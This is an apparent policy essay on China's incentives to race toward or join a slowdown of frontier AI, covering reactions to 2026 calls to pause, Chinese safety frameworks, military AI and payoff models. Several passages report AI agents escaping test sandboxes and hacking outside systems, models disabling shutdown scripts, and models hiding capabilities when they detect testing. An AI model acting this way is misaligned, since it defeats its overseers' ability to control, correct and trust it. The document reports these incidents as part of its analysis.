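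People who think China is racing to superintelligence can point to the nuclear tests it carried out after the Americans had stopped. But China stopped testing long before it had caught up with the United States, as the diffusion reading would suggest. A modest number of warheads was enough to deter an attack. Nobody knows whether a second-best AI system could protect a country in the same way. Chinese leaders might accept limits while still behind if they thought it could. But if they thought the first superintelligence would leave everyone else powerless, a Western proposal for limits would look to them like the test-ban talks of 1958, when China had no bomb and its leaders believed the negotiating powers wanted to keep it that way.

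AI limits would also be harder to check than limits on nuclear tests. Satellites can find a large data centre and its power supply, but they can't easily show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Other countries would need inspectors or monitoring devices inside, and China fought to restrict inspections even for nuclear tests. If the devices were built into American chips, China could again complain that one side controlled the means of checking.

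China gained financially by ending nuclear tests in 1996, because they earned it nothing and had cost it Japanese aid. A halt to AI training would reduce revenue for Alibaba and DeepSeek, which earn money from the models they train. China could drop its demand for "peaceful" nuclear explosions because no industry depended on them, but an agreement on AI would have to specify which commercial models companies could still train.

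## How Beijing answered the calls to slow AI in late 2026

China's replies to the calls to slow AI show how it reacts to a proposal, but they are weaker evidence of how it would respond to a Western halt already under way. In 2026 American laboratories paused parts of their work and their leaders urged the whole industry to slow down, but nobody stopped building frontier AI, and no Western government restrained its own developers. By contrast, when China carried out its last nuclear test, the other four powers had already stopped testing.

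### What was on offer

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. That month more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington for rules to slow AI development. Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reproduces a New York Times report on the letter.

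Two laboratories then paused some of their own work. Anthropic paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, according to Axios. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. Both companies paused to repair their safeguards and asked nothing of China, so Beijing had no request to answer.

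Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for much more on 12 September, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. He was worried by the Hugging Face attack and by the possibility that AI would soon improve itself without human help. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the former head of DeepMind, quickly agreed.

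Amodei also discussed China in the essay. He did not want it to speed up while America slowed down, according to etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service. He thought a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger" for the world and wanted Washington to keep its chip controls and take other measures to slow China, Mint reports. American companies would thus slow down by agreement, while a shortage of chips would slow Chinese companies.

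Amodei had a serious reason for combining the two. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, so if America slowed down and nothing held China back, China might take the lead. But Chinese readers understandably doubted his motives, because Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public and chip controls hurt its Chinese competitors.

President Trump refused to slow AI development. The day after the essay appeared, he said that America was ahead of China and that whoever won AI would win overall, though he accepted that some guardrails might be necessary. On 14 September he complained on social media of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. Senator Bernie Sanders was meanwhile drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with 20-year prison sentences for people who worked on it. The calls to slow AI continued into late November, though none had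 become American policy. Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, wrote at that time that "superintelligence is arriving", and a congresswoman demanded a pause, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### The first replies

The *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid, replied to Amodei within a day. Its editorial conceded that the essay looked reasonable on the surface but accused him of a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI, according to a Newsweek article retold by Vesti, a Bulgarian news site. The paper called the plan a "Cold War playbook" meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". It also warned that shutting China out would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development", as quoted in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. (Loss of control means that an AI system acts against people's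 wishes and they can't stop it.)

Even the harshest Chinese reply treated loss of control as a real danger. Three days earlier, the Guangming Online news site had carried a *Global Times* report on three Anthropic researchers who feared that AI might destroy humanity within the decade. The passage Cowhig translates relays their warning without mocking it or mentioning hidden motives. The *Global Times*' coverage turned hostile when the warning came with a plan to keep China behind.

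On 14 September, China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, compared the companies' proposal to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A government that rejected every limit on AI would have little reason to object to being left out, although the complaint could also be a debating point.

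The best-known Chinese reply came from the foreign ministry that same day. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as condemning "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In English this sounds as if he thought people were exaggerating the dangers of AI, but in the Chinese version published by Yicai, a business news outlet, he objected to people "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". Yicai reported that he had been asked about American companies that called Chinese AI a threat to the United States, while etnet reported that the question was about the calls to slow down.

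The Chinese wording fits a complaint about the "China threat" better than a denial that AI is dangerous. Mint reports that Guo also described the calls as part of a Cold War playbook. Neither Xinhua's nor Yicai's short account of his answer includes that phrase, but the *Global Times* editorial does.

Guo was milder the next day, when reporters asked him about the experts' warnings. He wanted governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" so that AI did not get out of control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). He said no country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should play the main role. This was as close as the ministry came to welcoming the American concern. But Guo did not mention slowing down, and agreement through the UN could take years.

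### The spy chief's article

The day after Amodei's essay appeared, State Security Minister Chen Yixin published an article on AI in a Cyberspace Administration magazine. He did not mention the American calls to slow AI, and there is no sign that anyone coordinated the timing, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). Some reports still treated the article as an answer to the Americans.

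Chen listed six main risks and put regime security first. He feared that "hostile forces" would use fake images and automated accounts to spread rumours and divide society. He also worried about spying, military uses and attacks on critical infrastructure. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious threats to that infrastructure.

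Most of these dangers come from foreigners who use AI against China, so slowing Chinese AI would do little to reduce them. If Mythos can find flaws in Chinese power stations, Beijing needs models that can find them first. Chen called AI the "core engine" of a new technological revolution and, in Mint's paraphrase, the main battleground of China's rivalry with America. He also warned that leading countries might use national security as an excuse to impose technology controls and monopolise industry standards.

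Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, notes that Chen followed official phrasing closely and borrowed from a speech Xi gave in July. Puel finds that Chinese leaders worry less about runaway AI than about keeping political control. Chen's job as minister of state security partly explains his emphasis on enemies. Chen's article supports the view that China is racing better than most Chinese documents do, but he describes a contest over security and does not name superintelligence as its goal.

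### Why the laboratories pressed on

No leading Chinese laboratory is known to have promised to slow down. Some engineers told the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, that an existential threat still seemed distant because they trailed American laboratories by months or more. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, said that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced.

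Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, concluded from this that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks". Mint's *AI race*, an opinion column, quotes the remark and adds that he acknowledged a need for balance. Xu is treating ignorance of a danger as a reason to approach it faster. If Chinese engineers are calm mainly because they are behind, they won't stay calm for long, because the lag is only four to seven months.

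Some of the dangers have already appeared in China. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 found a way out of the isolated environment in which researchers were testing its hacking ability. A recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warned that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy". Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek announced a pause in response.

The laboratories also want to go further. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the leaked transcript of a May meeting with investors showed Liang was devoted to building AGI. Z.AI is investing in AI that improves itself, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improvement "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. They expect American companies to solve the hard safety problems and plan to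 build on the results. On that view, an American slowdown spent on safety research would give them time to catch up and methods to copy.

### Official warnings about losing control

Chinese regulators were writing about runaway AI well before the American alarm of 2026. A framework that the Cyberspace Administration oversaw in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI might gain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could start with a sudden and unexpected "leap" in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. A later commentary on the regulator's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

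The warnings came too early for Beijing to have invented them to answer Amodei. Their dates also suggest that the foreign ministry's "fear-mongering" line was aimed at the American plan, since the ministry would otherwise have been ridiculing warnings that another part of the government had been writing for two years.

The 2026 update came out on 14 September, the same day as Guo's first reply. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, drafted it with research institutes and companies under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It contains recommendations, so it carries less weight than the regulator's binding rules.

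*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the Chinese standards committee TC260, says in its preface that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this trend will exceed human prediction and control. The earlier frameworks had described loss of control as a future possibility, but version 3.0 says the process that could lead to it has already begun.

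The drafters also described misbehaviour that developers had already reported. Some models refused to shut down and disabled the script that was supposed to stop them. Others detected that they were being tested and hid what they could do. Another model broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to get a better score, a description that matches the Hugging Face attack but doesn't name it.

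TC260's response is to govern AI while developing it. Its statement of principles makes promoting innovation the "first priority" and also calls for research into shared international rules on catastrophic AI risks. The Chinese framework lists export controls as a risk because "individual countries" can use them to cut off chips and software. Amodei proposed chip controls as a way to make AI safer, so the two sides would have to settle that disagreement before they could agree on a slowdown.

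Officials have turned some of their concern into duties for developers. In May the Cyberspace Administration, the economic planner and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at spotting, blocking and undoing an agent's improper actions. Officials are also drafting a compulsory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs the AI safety group Concordia AI, told Reuters it would be the first in the world, according to The Standard.

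Anthropic has proposed permanent outside monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. Chinese developers may hire outside assessors, and researchers can examine the many Chinese models that anyone can download. But an outsider who inspects a released model learns nothing about a stronger one still in training, and a slowdown would have to cover models in training.

### Xi on human control

Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July that "we should ensure that AI is always under human control." He then asked other countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a reference to American chip controls. Together, the remarks amount to a Chinese position that AI needs limits and that America should not use those limits to hold others back.

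At the conference, Xi mostly offered other countries access to AI. China's Foreign Ministry (2026), in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, lists 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. China had launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai the day before. These measures would spread Chinese technology and win friends but would not slow anyone's development of frontier models.

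A week later a commentator on the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, used the Hugging Face attack to discuss whether AI could get out of control. He quoted the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent, and the sceptic Yann LeCun. He concluded that more and more people saw the risk as real, but insisted that humanity must "by no means" refuse to develop AI. He criticised America for leaving safety to the market and Europe for stifling innovation with strict regulation. He advised leading companies to proceed prudently.

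### The "intelligence explosion" article

According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), *Qiushi* itself went further on 16 November, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

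Readers disagree about how much it signals. Some think the journal was giving its own view and that policy has not changed. Others question the translation "intelligence explosion", which in English means runaway recursive self-improvement. The Chinese term, *zhineng baofa*, can also mean "intelligence burst", which might only mean rapid progress.

The translation matters less than it seems, because TC260 had already described recursive self-improvement in plain terms two months earlier, and a threat to human survival is serious whatever causes it. The article's authority is harder to judge, because a theory journal guides officials' thinking but does not give them orders. *Qiushi* did not call for AI development to slow down, and no ministry is known to have changed its plans because of the article.

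Warnings about loss of control have spread beyond the regulators. They appeared in a standards committee's framework in 2024, and both Xi and the Party's theory journal discussed the subject in 2026. A leadership preparing officials for an agreement on AI would probably start this way, but so would one that wanted to look responsible while pressing ahead with AI development.

### From Washington to Shenzhen

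Trump and Xi discussed AI at a three-day summit in Washington in late September. They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Such a channel would let one government warn the other if, for example, an AI system escaped and attacked computers abroad, but it would not require either country to slow AI development.

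Beijing was more reserved than the White House about "super intelligence", the name Trump and Xi had agreed to use for AI. The foreign ministry wrote that it "attaches importance" to Trump's choice of words, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

As Xi flew home, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of at least a year, well above the four to seven months estimated from independent tests. He also said that the leading country had no reason to open up its technology. If he meant it, Beijing had no offer from the US government to consider that autumn, whatever Amodei proposed.

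Progress after the summit was slow. By the time Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their governments had agreed only "in principle to explore" a way to notify each other of incidents, and its scope was still unclear, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The dialogue scheduled for November has produced no known agreement. Washington had meanwhile restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

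China's record of the Shenzhen meeting has one sentence on AI. According to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. He had said much the same in July, so the statement can't be a response to the *Qiushi* article published three days before the meeting. The record does not mention the chip restrictions.

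On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, which extends the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The Chinese record, however, contains general support for cooperation on AI safety but no mention of guardrails. No published text specifies what the guardrails would limit or who would check compliance.

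Beijing had other reasons to be friendly. It wanted to stop Washington from adding more export controls, and their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, described Trump as "Xi's best option" because other American politicians wanted tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. A vague sentence about AI safety was an easy way to please Trump, and it would be a mistake to read much into Xi's wording when he mainly needed Trump's goodwill that day.

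Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested a better test, which is whether officials turn the leaders' agreements into working arrangements. The presidents planned to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. An incident channel with named contacts and a list of what to report would be modest evidence that both governments are serious.

### Scientists who would slow down

Some prominent Chinese scientists favour slowing down. The clearest example is Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. In January he discussed superintelligence with a commentator in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. China Daily later published an English version, which Jin (2026) presents in *Superintelligence development* under the motto "Better slow than sorry".

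Zeng regards AGI as a tool with broad uses. He thinks superintelligence would be more like a living thing, with thoughts that people could not follow and might not be able to control. Developers now teach models human values by having people rate their answers, and Zeng expects this method to fail on a system cleverer than its teachers. He would rather take longer and build safety in from the start than risk an irreversible disaster. At a forum in Beijing in July, he said that the risk of AI causing human extinction had always existed and that people must not forget their duty to control it, according to Sina's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

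jacquesthibs has the impression that many people in Chinese AI companies similarly take AGI seriously now, but not superintelligence. A government that thought this way could fund AGI generously as a tool for industry and still see no point in building something it could not control, particularly since the Party is wary of powers outside its command.

It is hard to tell how much influence Zeng has. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese policy does not all come from Xi and that scientists help to frame it. Editors at *People's Daily* would hardly have given Zeng space if the leadership found his views unacceptable. His concerns about control also appear in official documents, though the regulator had already adopted them in 2024 and many other experts share them.

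TC260, *Qiushi* and Xi all warn, as Zeng does, about losing control, but none of them has publicly endorsed the slower pace he proposes. China Daily printed a notice with the interview that the views were not necessarily its own. Zeng also says that the countries with the most advanced AI bear the greater responsibility to prevent reckless development. That principle is reasonable, and it puts most of the burden on America.

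### What Beijing turned down

In its replies of September 2026, Beijing rejected Amodei's particular package, under which American companies would set the pace and chip controls would hold China back. This doesn't show that China would reject every slowdown, although the replies seem to support an argument that Thompson often hears in the American AI industry. The argument is that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't.

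A simple calculation shows why the terms matter. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries are advancing at the same speed. The table counts progress in months at today's pace, and the slower speeds are invented.

| Who slows down | China reaches today's American level in | China's gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | 6 months of progress |
| Only America, to half speed | 6 months | None |
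| Both, to half speed | 12 months | 6 months of progress |
| America to half speed, China to a quarter | 24 months | 9 months of progress |

Amodei wanted to avoid the second row, in which China catches up within a year. Chip controls would move China towards the third row without its consent, or into the fourth if they worked very well. Even an equal slowdown disadvantages the country that is behind, because the gap stays the same size and takes twice as long to close. The Chinese complaint about preserving American dominance therefore has some basis, whether or not Amodei intended that effect.

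The United States and China could instead agree to stop at a fixed level of capability, which would let Chinese laboratories continue until they reached it. Similarly, China finished most of its essential nuclear tests before it stopped under the test ban. Washington could also offer chips for ordinary commercial use in return for limits on the largest training runs. Either arrangement would need inspections that both governments trusted. No American administration has offered China anything like this, so China's refusal of Amodei's plan doesn't show whether it would accept such terms.

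Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries face a real prisoner's dilemma, in which each is tempted to keep going whatever the other does. But he doubts that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, an idea he says nuclear security specialists find hard to accept. If Chinese leaders share his doubts, they have less to fear from a limit that leaves them somewhat behind.

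Beijing has not offered a mutual slowdown either. It had good opportunities at the Shanghai conference, which Xi hosted, and at two summits with Trump. A Chinese proposal for equal limits and inspections would have embarrassed Washington and appealed to the Americans who were calling for a pause. Chinese leaders may have expected Trump to refuse, or feared that he would accept. They may also not want any limits while their laboratories are still behind.

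## What the cases show about Beijing's incentives

Beijing has not set up a visible superintelligence programme or offered to slow down alongside the West. The table shows how its conduct scores against the five criteria for a centralised programme (a named goal, one command, pooled compute, pooled staff and no rivals) and which interpretation each case supports.

| Case | What Beijing did | Criteria met | Reading it supports | How strongly |
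|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI plans, 2017–2026 | Set targets for adoption and asked the country to "explore" AGI | None | Diffusion | Moderately; a secret goal would not appear |
| Nvidia chips, 2025–2026 | Kept most H200s out and favoured Chinese suppliers | None | Neither fully, but it counts against a sprint | Fairly strongly, because the policy was costly |
| AI laboratories | Let rivals compete, kept their staff in China and pressed them to match Mythos | None | Mostly diffusion; the push after Mythos supports racing | Strongly against a programme, weakly on aims |
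| Nuclear weapons | Put other projects second | All five | Racing, if leaders feel threatened | Weakly for AI; the economy was very different |
| EUV machines | Hid and coordinated thousands of engineers | One fully, three in part | Racing, if foreigners refuse to sell | Weakly; Beijing wants chips for many reasons |
| Made in China 2025 | Set targets and let provinces and firms compete | One, a named goal | Diffusion | Weakly; the plan did not cover AI |
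| Nuclear test ban | Tested for almost four years after the Americans stopped, then stopped while still behind | Not applicable | Racing at first, then diffusion | Weakly; it is a single case |
| Calls to slow AI, 2026 | Rejected an American plan and offered none of its own | Not applicable | Neither | Weakly; no Western government had slowed down |

The first two rows overlap because the same economic planners were involved in both. The Standing Committee may see AI differently from those planners. Beijing has met most of the criteria only outside AI, so it evidently knows how to centralise but has so far seen too little reason to do so in AI.

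### What the armed forces want

Military advantage is the most obvious reason for a state programme. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 public requests for bids on AI-related work that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) issued in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted help finding American ships and submarines, countering satellites, making and detecting deepfakes, and predicting unrest from news and social media. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once across 200 miles.

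Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months, which is enough to build a prototype but not a frontier laboratory. The army also spread its money widely. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 AI contract awards in the same two years to 1,560 organisations, only 338 of which won more than one.

These documents were unclassified, so they can't rule out a secret project, but later evidence suggests that the PLA still relies on commercial models. According to a congressional report summarised in *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the PLA used DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen in cyber exercises and looked for servers that could run them for a command system. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit also visited Z.AI's headquarters several times, most recently in August.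 Nobody outside knows what they discussed. The two committees behind the report want to keep Chinese models out of American government work, so they have reason to stress the military connection.

Military researchers use American technology too. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents found that some researchers had trained Chinese systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*, in The Straits Times, reports that at least seven university laboratories that support the armed forces have tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. An army with priority access to a secret national cluster would have less need to seek American chips and model outputs, though university researchers might not know about such a cluster.

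These purchases reflect a real ambition. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, based on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, found that defence scholars saw AI as a unique chance to catch up with or overtake the American military. *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (Select Committee on China, 2026) argues that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", partly to strengthen its armed forces. Beijing's chip policy supports that claim, but China could control every layer of the technology and still have many competing laboratories.

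Xi may also hope that AI will make up for officers he doesn't trust. By January 2026, five of the six men he had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim's *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) connects these purges with the PLA's enthusiasm for AI. Probasco and colleagues agree that the PLA sees decision software as a remedy for weak officers.

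Yet the army's newspaper still publishes articles saying that people must command. Lim searched its articles for key phrases and found 45 in 2018 that gave human commanders the final say over AI, and 153 in 2025. That was a 3.4-fold rise, compared with a 2.6-fold rise in articles about AI in general. The newspaper prints what the Central Military Commission authorises, so the count reflects official doctrine rather than what officers believe. Commanders could hardly keep a meaningful final say over a system whose reasoning they couldn't follow. The armed forces therefore have strong reasons to want good hacking models and fast adoption, but much weaker reasons to ask for superintelligence.

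### Fear of an American monopoly

A fear that America will get superintelligence first could change that. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI first takes over AI research, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to invent new weapons and defences, perhaps good enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. Finally, it can disarm everyone else with little harm to itself. A Chinese leader who believed all this would have to race, sabotage the Americans or negotiate from a weaker position.

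China's economic plans fit what Amadori and colleagues call the "replacement doctrine", in which AI takes over many human tasks without overturning the balance of power. Some officials use stronger language. According to ChinaTalk, Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, called it the "strategic commanding height" of great-power competition. But that phrase describes AI as an important advantage to hold, which is a weaker claim than saying that whoever gets it first will rule the world.

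In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give reasons to doubt the doctrine. A country might need to be many steps ahead before it could dominate others, and a rival just behind could copy or steal the leader's models. They think AI companies cannot yet protect their models from a determined state. China is only months behind and has capable spies, so Beijing may think it is safe enough following closely, which is much cheaper than a crash programme.

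That insurance would fail if recursive self-improvement turned a lead of a few months into an enormous one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that leaders tend to dismiss such ideas as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. Fear of a monopoly is probably weak in Beijing today, but it could become the main reason for a programme within weeks of an American breakthrough.

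### What pooling the chips would gain

The shortage of chips is a more immediate argument for centralising. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them across small clusters, many of them underused. We can estimate what Beijing would gain by pooling them. Suppose it took half of the country's official computing capacity, which was 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, and ran it for 90 days at 40 per cent of its theoretical speed:

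1.09 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about seven times the compute xAI used for Grok 4, and about seven times what DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia could supply in the same period. Assuming the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, a sevenfold gain equals about 17 months of growth, which is more than the four to seven months by which China trails.

The real gain would be much smaller, because the official total includes old and weak chips in many cities that nobody could join into a single training run. Pooling would also help only once, since after that the programme would grow no faster than the supply of chips. Companies and hospitals would lose half of their computing power just as officials were trying to meet the AI Plus targets. Still, pooling is the only step that could plausibly move China to the frontier without new technology, so this incentive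 deserves more weight than the military one.

### Distrust of private power

The Party doesn't like companies to become too powerful. According to ChinaTalk, Premier Li Keqiang courted Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2013, but regulators later cracked down on the company. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 and then waited months for permission to release it to the public.

Such episodes show that Beijing can discipline a technology company without taking it over. A single programme might even make control harder, because one official or executive would run the most powerful technology in the country. At present several founders compete, and Xi can favour one over another. He has removed generals he appointed himself, so he would probably worry about the head of a programme as well.

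This incentive would grow if a company built a superintelligence. Beijing might tolerate private laboratories that sell chatbots, but it is hard to imagine any Chinese leader letting DeepSeek's founder control such a system.

### Reasons to hold back

Money is a minor obstacle, since Beijing spends far more each year on other industries than a large AI programme would cost. Losing competition between laboratories would be a bigger problem, because a planner who closed most of them would have to guess which approach was right.

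Chinese scientists disagree about that. Transformer reports that Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner (computing's highest honour), thinks true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI adds that Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and less capital, so it wouldn't make sense for them to stake everything on scaling.

Unemployment is another worry for Beijing. In 2023 the statistics office stopped publishing the youth unemployment rate for several months after it passed 21 per cent. A system that could do nearly all intellectual work would threaten the job prospects of graduates who were already struggling. But Beijing is pressing ahead with AI Plus, which threatens them too. An ageing population makes it easier to do so. According to the New York Times report relayed by Enikos, China needs intelligent robots to take over as workers leave the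 labour market. Fear of unemployment may affect how quickly Beijing introduces AI and where, but it probably won't determine whether Beijing builds superintelligence.

The fear of losing control matters more, because a system the Party could not command would threaten its rule as well as everyone's safety. But this fear is a weak argument against centralising, because officials could supervise one guarded laboratory more easily than five companies in a price war. If they became convinced that someone in China was about to build superintelligence, the same fear might lead them to take over the work, either to stop it or to run it more carefully.

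A programme could also provoke Washington. Rival states might sabotage any project that seemed about to give its owner domination, and a centralised programme would put Beijing's best chips and people in one obvious target. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either country would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's research while that research still looked harmless. They think the danger would rise sharply if one side could see the other's AI improving itself, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

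At the end of 2026, Beijing has, on balance, more reason not to centralise than to do so. Centralising would immediately reduce competition and disrupt customers, while most of the benefits depend on superintelligence being both possible and close. Easing the chip shortage is a benefit that doesn't depend on superintelligence, so if American controls tightened enough, Beijing might pool compute for a limited purpose without adopting the rest of a programme.

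### A model of the choice when the West slows down

Suppose that Western governments and laboratories slow down and ask China to join them. For Beijing, racing is worth W if it goes well and costs L if people lose control of the AI, which happens with probability p. Joining is worth S. The expected value of racing is:

(1 − p)W − pL

Racing beats joining only if this is greater than S, which means:

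p < (W − S) / (W + L)

With W = 10, S = 6 and L = 90, the threshold is 4 ÷ 100, or 4 per cent. If Beijing thinks the risk is higher than that, it should join. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. L is large because such a disaster could destroy the Party along with much else.

Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the West cheats, and that this leaves China with a loss of 20 instead of a gain of 6. Joining is then worth:

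0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8

The threshold rises to 9.2 per cent, so Beijing would race at more than twice the risk it would otherwise accept. The table shows how other assumptions change the result.

| Assumption | Beijing should race if the risk is below |
|---|---|
| The West keeps its word | 4 per cent |
| The West cheats with probability 0.2 | 9.2 per cent |
| Inspections cut that probability to 0.05 | 5.3 per cent |
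| No cheating, but the terms keep China in second place (S = 2) | 8 per cent |
| No cheating, but the winner dominates the world (W = 30) | 20 per cent |

Verification works mainly by making cheating less likely, but it could also reveal cheating early, before it did China as much harm. Inspectors would have to visit Chinese data centres as well as American ones, because otherwise China might do best by joining and cheating, an option the model leaves out. But the inspectors might learn Chinese secrets, which would lower S.

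In July a commentator on the Party journal's website quoted Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing control, which is above the threshold in every row but the last. A leader who accepted even the lower figure and did not believe in world domination should want a deal. Beijing hasn't proposed one, which suggests that its leaders think the risk is smaller or expect worse terms. They may also never have framed the choice this way.

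The model treats p as fixed, but it would change as China advanced. The chance of a new kind of disaster is low while Chinese laboratories are building what American ones have already built, and rises once they reach the frontier. Beijing could therefore sensibly keep going until it had nearly caught up before considering a stop, much as it finished its most important nuclear tests before it stopped testing. A Western pause of a few months would end before China got that close.

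China would suffer from a loss of control anywhere in the world. If the West cheated, Beijing's restraint would not protect it from a Western accident. So p should include only the extra danger from China's own racing, which is smaller when others are racing too.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a different model, in which each country chooses without knowing what the other will do. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. They then lower the score for mutual racing to 1 because it is so dangerous, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a lead might not bring domination.

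After these changes, a country that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing, but one that expects its rival to race still gets a payoff of 1 by racing instead of 0. Racing therefore never does worse than holding back. This case for restraint also depends on the claim that when one country races, the other becomes more likely to race too.

### Would an American project provoke a Chinese one?

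The atomic bomb is the usual evidence for this claim. *Winning arms races*, an essay on Gwern.net, argues that once the Americans had the bomb, everyone else was bound to want it, especially the Soviet Union. That is only partly right, because Stalin had started a small atomic project in 1943, though he expanded it enormously after Hiroshima. American nuclear threats later helped persuade Mao to build his own bomb.

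Some prominent Americans expect the same with AI. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and two co-authors warned in a paper that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack (covered in Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Rendall and colleagues think that China is not racing now but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

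American rhetoric can also weaken people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at an AI conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that began by declaring a race for "global dominance". According to Transformer, a Chinese participant remarked that this made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one anecdote, but a race could plausibly start this way without any order from Xi.

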